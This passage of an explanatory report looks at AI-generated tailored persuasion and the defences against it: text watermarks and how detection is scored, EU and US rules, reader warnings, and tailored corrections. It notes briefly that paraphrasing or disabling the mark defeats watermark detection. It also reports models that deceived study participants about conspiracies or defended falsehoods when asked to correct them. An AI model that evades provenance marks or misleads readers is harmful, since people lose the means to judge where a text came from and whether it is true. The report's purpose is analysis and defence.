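A program adds a text watermark while the model writes. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before the model chooses each word. It then slightly raises the probability of the green words. The split keeps changing, so readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can reconstruct it and count the green words.

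In unmarked text, about half the words are green by chance. If g of a text's n words are green, the detector calculates

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the expected count. If 130 of 200 words are green, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain that many green words. A 25-word post with 16 green words has almost the same share, but its z is only 1.4, and about one in nine unmarked posts of that length would contain at least that many. A watermark is therefore much more useful for articles than for short comments.

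Tailoring interferes less with a watermark than with detectors that measure predictability. A model that writes like a teenager or a gardener still favours the watermark's green words, so the mark remains whatever the style. The mark is weaker where the model has little choice of words, such as in a quotation.

Rewording the text with another model weakens the watermark far more. Suppose only 30% of the original word pairs in a 200-word text survive. Those pairs produce green words 65% of the time and the rest do so half the time, so the text would contain about 109 green words. About one unmarked text in nine would contain at least that many. Someone running an open-weight model can usually switch off the program that adds the watermark instead of rewording the text. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

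OpenAI is further along in marking images than text. In its election plans, it describes adding SynthID, a watermark that can survive screenshots, to its images and previewing a public tool to check for it, but it presents no equivalent for text.

### Marking and labelling under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable way, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, a guide from Luxembourg's industry federation. Organisations that use these systems must clearly label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

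These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, notes that a July amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not the transparency duties. The only exception was for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to compliance guides from ComplianceHub and Usercentrics. That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to judge how well the rule works.

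A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, to offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand, and to test both before putting a system on the market (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

The labelling duty exempts AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency that runs fake news sites could try to rely on this exemption by having an employee read each article. Covert operators could also ignore the duty, since they want readers to believe that people wrote their posts.

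Article 50 also applies to open-weight systems. A developer that offers one in the EU must build in marking, but can't stop users from removing it. The Act therefore has more influence over the system a developer releases than over how a propagandist uses it.

Accurately labeling a message as AI-generated may do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference. Disbelief doesn't explain the result, since 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. Readers can learn from a label that an AI wrote an argument, but not whether the argument is true or was tailored to them.

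### Limits on using personal data

The EU also restricts how political advertisers choose their audiences. Under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, they can use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected it directly from the person and got explicit consent for this use. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent. Political ads must also carry a label and the name of whoever paid for them.

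Two broader laws add to these limits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing sensitive data without explicit consent or another specific justification. It restricts processing such as inferring someone's politics from their old posts, as the Zurich team did on Reddit. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for ad targeting, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling.

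Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both blamed the new regulation's demands. By October 2025, nobody could openly buy a political ad on either company's services there. The bans closed a route for both tailored propaganda and honest campaigns. New parties with few followers lose a quick way to reach voters. Meta's ban also covers ads on social issues, so it affects charities too.

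These limits do little about tailoring that uses no personal data. The requests in PerDisNews named groups such as parents or rural residents, not individuals. Readers of a farming forum have already sorted themselves by interest, so an operator can ask a model for a post aimed at farmers and put it there without building a profile or buying an ad.

The advertising regulation doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and posts from invented personas are designed to look like such opinions. If a political organisation secretly runs the fake account, its posts may legally count as advertising even though it didn't pay the platform, but someone must first discover who is behind them.

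The Digital Services Act goes further because it isn't limited to ads. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. However, the Act leaves platforms considerable freedom in how they do this, and they can act only against networks they find. It also has little effect on private messages, such as those sent to the Iranian activist's contacts.

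### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal law that limits political targeting the way Regulation 2024/900 does, and no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal campaign rules require many online ads to state who paid for them, and bar foreign nationals from spending money on US elections. Google and Meta still sell political ads there. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the Constitution protects much false political speech.

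Some US states restrict deceptive AI-generated content about candidates, but courts have struck down some of these laws. OpenAI supports a Senate bill that would forbid knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates for election purposes. The bill would not cover false claims about vaccines or a foreign war. OpenAI also supports a bill that would only require a report with voluntary guidelines to help election offices deal with AI. American readers therefore depend more than Europeans do on what companies choose to forbid.

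### Teaching readers to recognise targeting

Readers might still resist a tailored message that laws and platforms let through if they noticed it was aimed at them. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tested a simple way to improve this skill. In their first experiment, 284 women in the UK judged whether each of ten beauty ads was aimed at someone with their own personality. Five of the ads were for extraverts, including one that said "Love the spotlight", and five were for introverts.

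Before judging the ads, about half of the participants answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they compared with other people. The rest did the same for a trait unrelated to the ads. The first group judged 90% of the ads correctly, compared with 64% in the second group, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, the questionnaire helped even without the feedback, but merely reading a description of extraversion did not.

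The exercise prepared people for the exact trait the advertisers had used, but someone reading a post about vaccines doesn't know whether the writer tailored it to their age, their politics or their worries about their children. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also measured whether people recognised the ads, not whether recognising them made the ads less persuasive.

Carrella and colleagues addressed that second question in three studies of British political ads matched to people's openness to experience. Each participant rated five ads that didn't match their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching ads came with a pop-up warning that the text appeared to be written to appeal to the participant. The table shows the results on a five-point scale of persuasiveness. The last row divides the warning's effect by the matching ads' advantage over the non-matching ones.

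| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Advantage of matching ads | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Reduction with a warning | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Share of the advantage removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

The results are better evidence that warnings don't eliminate the advantage of targeting than that they do nothing. Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only barely. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no practical effect, because all three reductions were reliably smaller than 0.126 points. But 0.126 points is 59% to 85% of the advantage the warnings were meant to remove, so a warning could cancel half of that advantage and still count as having no practical effect.

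The warning may have been weak because it gave people no reason to think an ad was wrong. Some may even have taken it as confirmation that the ad suited them. Carrella and colleagues also point out that people accept personalised content more readily than the data collection behind it. Participants knew the targeting relied on surveys they had answered, which probably seemed less intrusive than secret tracking.

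### Warning readers about the speaker's motives

Warning people that a speaker may be set up to persuade them has worked much better, at least with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a language model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short notice saying such models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the shift in their attitudes by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

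The notice didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI, but the experiments didn't test whether it also makes people resist accurate information from a chatbot. After being warned that a model might try to persuade them, some participants may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

Orchinik and Rand measured changes in attitude after a conversation, while Carrella and colleagues collected ratings of short ads, so the studies don't show exactly why one warning worked better. A plausible reason is that people look harder for missing facts when they know a speaker may be hiding some. The notice is also much easier to use with a chatbot than with disinformation on a forum, because a company can simply put it above the chat window. A forum platform has to suspect that a farmer is fake before it can put the notice beside the farmer's post.

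### Corrections tailored to the reader

Corrections can work even after a model has misled someone. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants learned that a model had deceived them, and another copy of the model then rebutted each false claim from their conversation. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the second copy had access to everything the first had said, whereas a fact-checker rarely has a record of the posts a particular reader has seen, and that reader may never see the correction.

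Some researchers have tried to make corrections more convincing by changing the arguments or style to suit the reader. Tailored disinformation uses the same method, but these corrections start from a true claim. *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel et al., 2024) found that explanations tailored to readers' demographics and beliefs helped them identify misinformation.

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested a tailored bot in a setting like social media, where its response appeared alongside other people's. They asked 1,265 people to rate true and false political statements on a five-point scale. The control group then saw three other people's responses, while the treatment group saw two people's responses and one from a bot that adapted its sources and rhetoric to each participant.

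People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. (One table in the paper has the two groups' labels reversed, but the text and the other results show that the treatment group moved further.) About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once. Even excluding the bot, the treatment group tended to follow people with more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed.

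The researchers did not test an untailored bot for comparison, so the whole benefit may have come from accurate information. They also told the bot whether each statement was true, and it could draw on a database of more than 70,000 news articles. A reply to a new rumour may lack both advantages.

*Using Personalisation to Tackle Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Media* (Barman, 2025) compared tailored help with a standard version in a simulation, and the tailored version did better. Its two experiments with real users showed that people respond differently to the same intervention. That is a reason to try tailoring, but it doesn't establish that the finished system works.

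### When tailored replies go wrong

The most detailed evidence on how tailored replies fail comes from studies of *counterspeech*, replies that challenge abusive comments. An early trial, *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, 2024), found that tailored replies could seem more adequate and persuasive than generic ones. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) then compared 36 ways of producing tailored replies. A Llama 2 model answered 128 toxic comments from political subreddits, and nearly 4,800 people rated replies from seven of the versions.

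Light tailoring helped a little. The best version gave an ordinary instruction-tuned model the preceding messages and ten of the user's earlier comments. People who saw only the toxic comment and the reply rated its replies significantly better than the generic version's on adequacy and on how likely they seemed to persuade the comment's author. The improvement was less clear among people who also saw the context.

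All four versions with further training did worse than the generic one, although people thought they sounded more human. One received the same messages and user history as the best version, but the researchers had also fine-tuned it on Reddit conversations and examples of counterspeech. About 91% of its replies didn't try to moderate the discussion, for example by asking the person to be civil, and 9% were toxic themselves. The best version had neither problem. About 19% of the Reddit exchanges used for training were toxic, so the model had learned the community's toxic behavior as well as its style.

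The fine-tuned replies also averaged only 17 tokens, compared with 74 for the best version. This makes it more plausible that brevity weakened the community-adapted replies in the Zurich experiment too.

These ratings measure how persuasive the replies seemed to bystanders, not whether abusive users changed their behaviour. The replies could do worse in practice. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and others in which replies adapted to hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting.

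A model asked to write a correction can defend the falsehood instead. When asked to argue against a false claim, open-weight models in the ten-language study supported it about as often as they opposed it. Macko got the same result after removing refusals and garbled posts. The Gemma 3 models, which tailored their posts best, were among those that tended to support the claim.

Better-worded requests to the model might solve much of the problem. Giving it a published fact-check and having a person read each reply before posting it would be safer still. But every human check reduces the speed and scale that make automatic corrections attractive.

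### The personal data that helpful tailoring needs

Tailoring a correction to an individual takes much the same information as tailoring propaganda. The bot used by Proma and colleagues predicted each person's preferred news sources and style of argument from information about them. Cima and colleagues used people's earlier comments. Even the warning tool that Carrella and colleagues have in mind would need information about a reader's personality to detect that an ad matched it.

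Collecting personal data to tailor corrections can cause harm even when the purpose is good. A database that shows which arguments work on which people is useful to anyone who steals or buys it. It may also record political opinions, which EU law treats as sensitive even when a fact-checker processes them. Proma and colleagues suggest asking for consent, auditing the system and not collecting data that identifies anyone. These safeguards would help, but the people who consent to receive corrections may be those who need them least.

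Corrections can avoid most of this problem by addressing a group instead of an individual. A health service can write for new parents without knowing who they are. Readers could also choose between a short explanation and a detailed one, so nobody has to guess which they prefer.

Whether fact-checkers should collect more data about readers also depends on how much it would improve their corrections. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring increased a model's persuasiveness far less than telling it to rely on facts and evidence did. If corrections work in a similar way, fact-checkers would gain more from better evidence than from a profile of the reader. They would have to check the model's evidence themselves, because the same instruction also made the newer GPT-4o less accurate.
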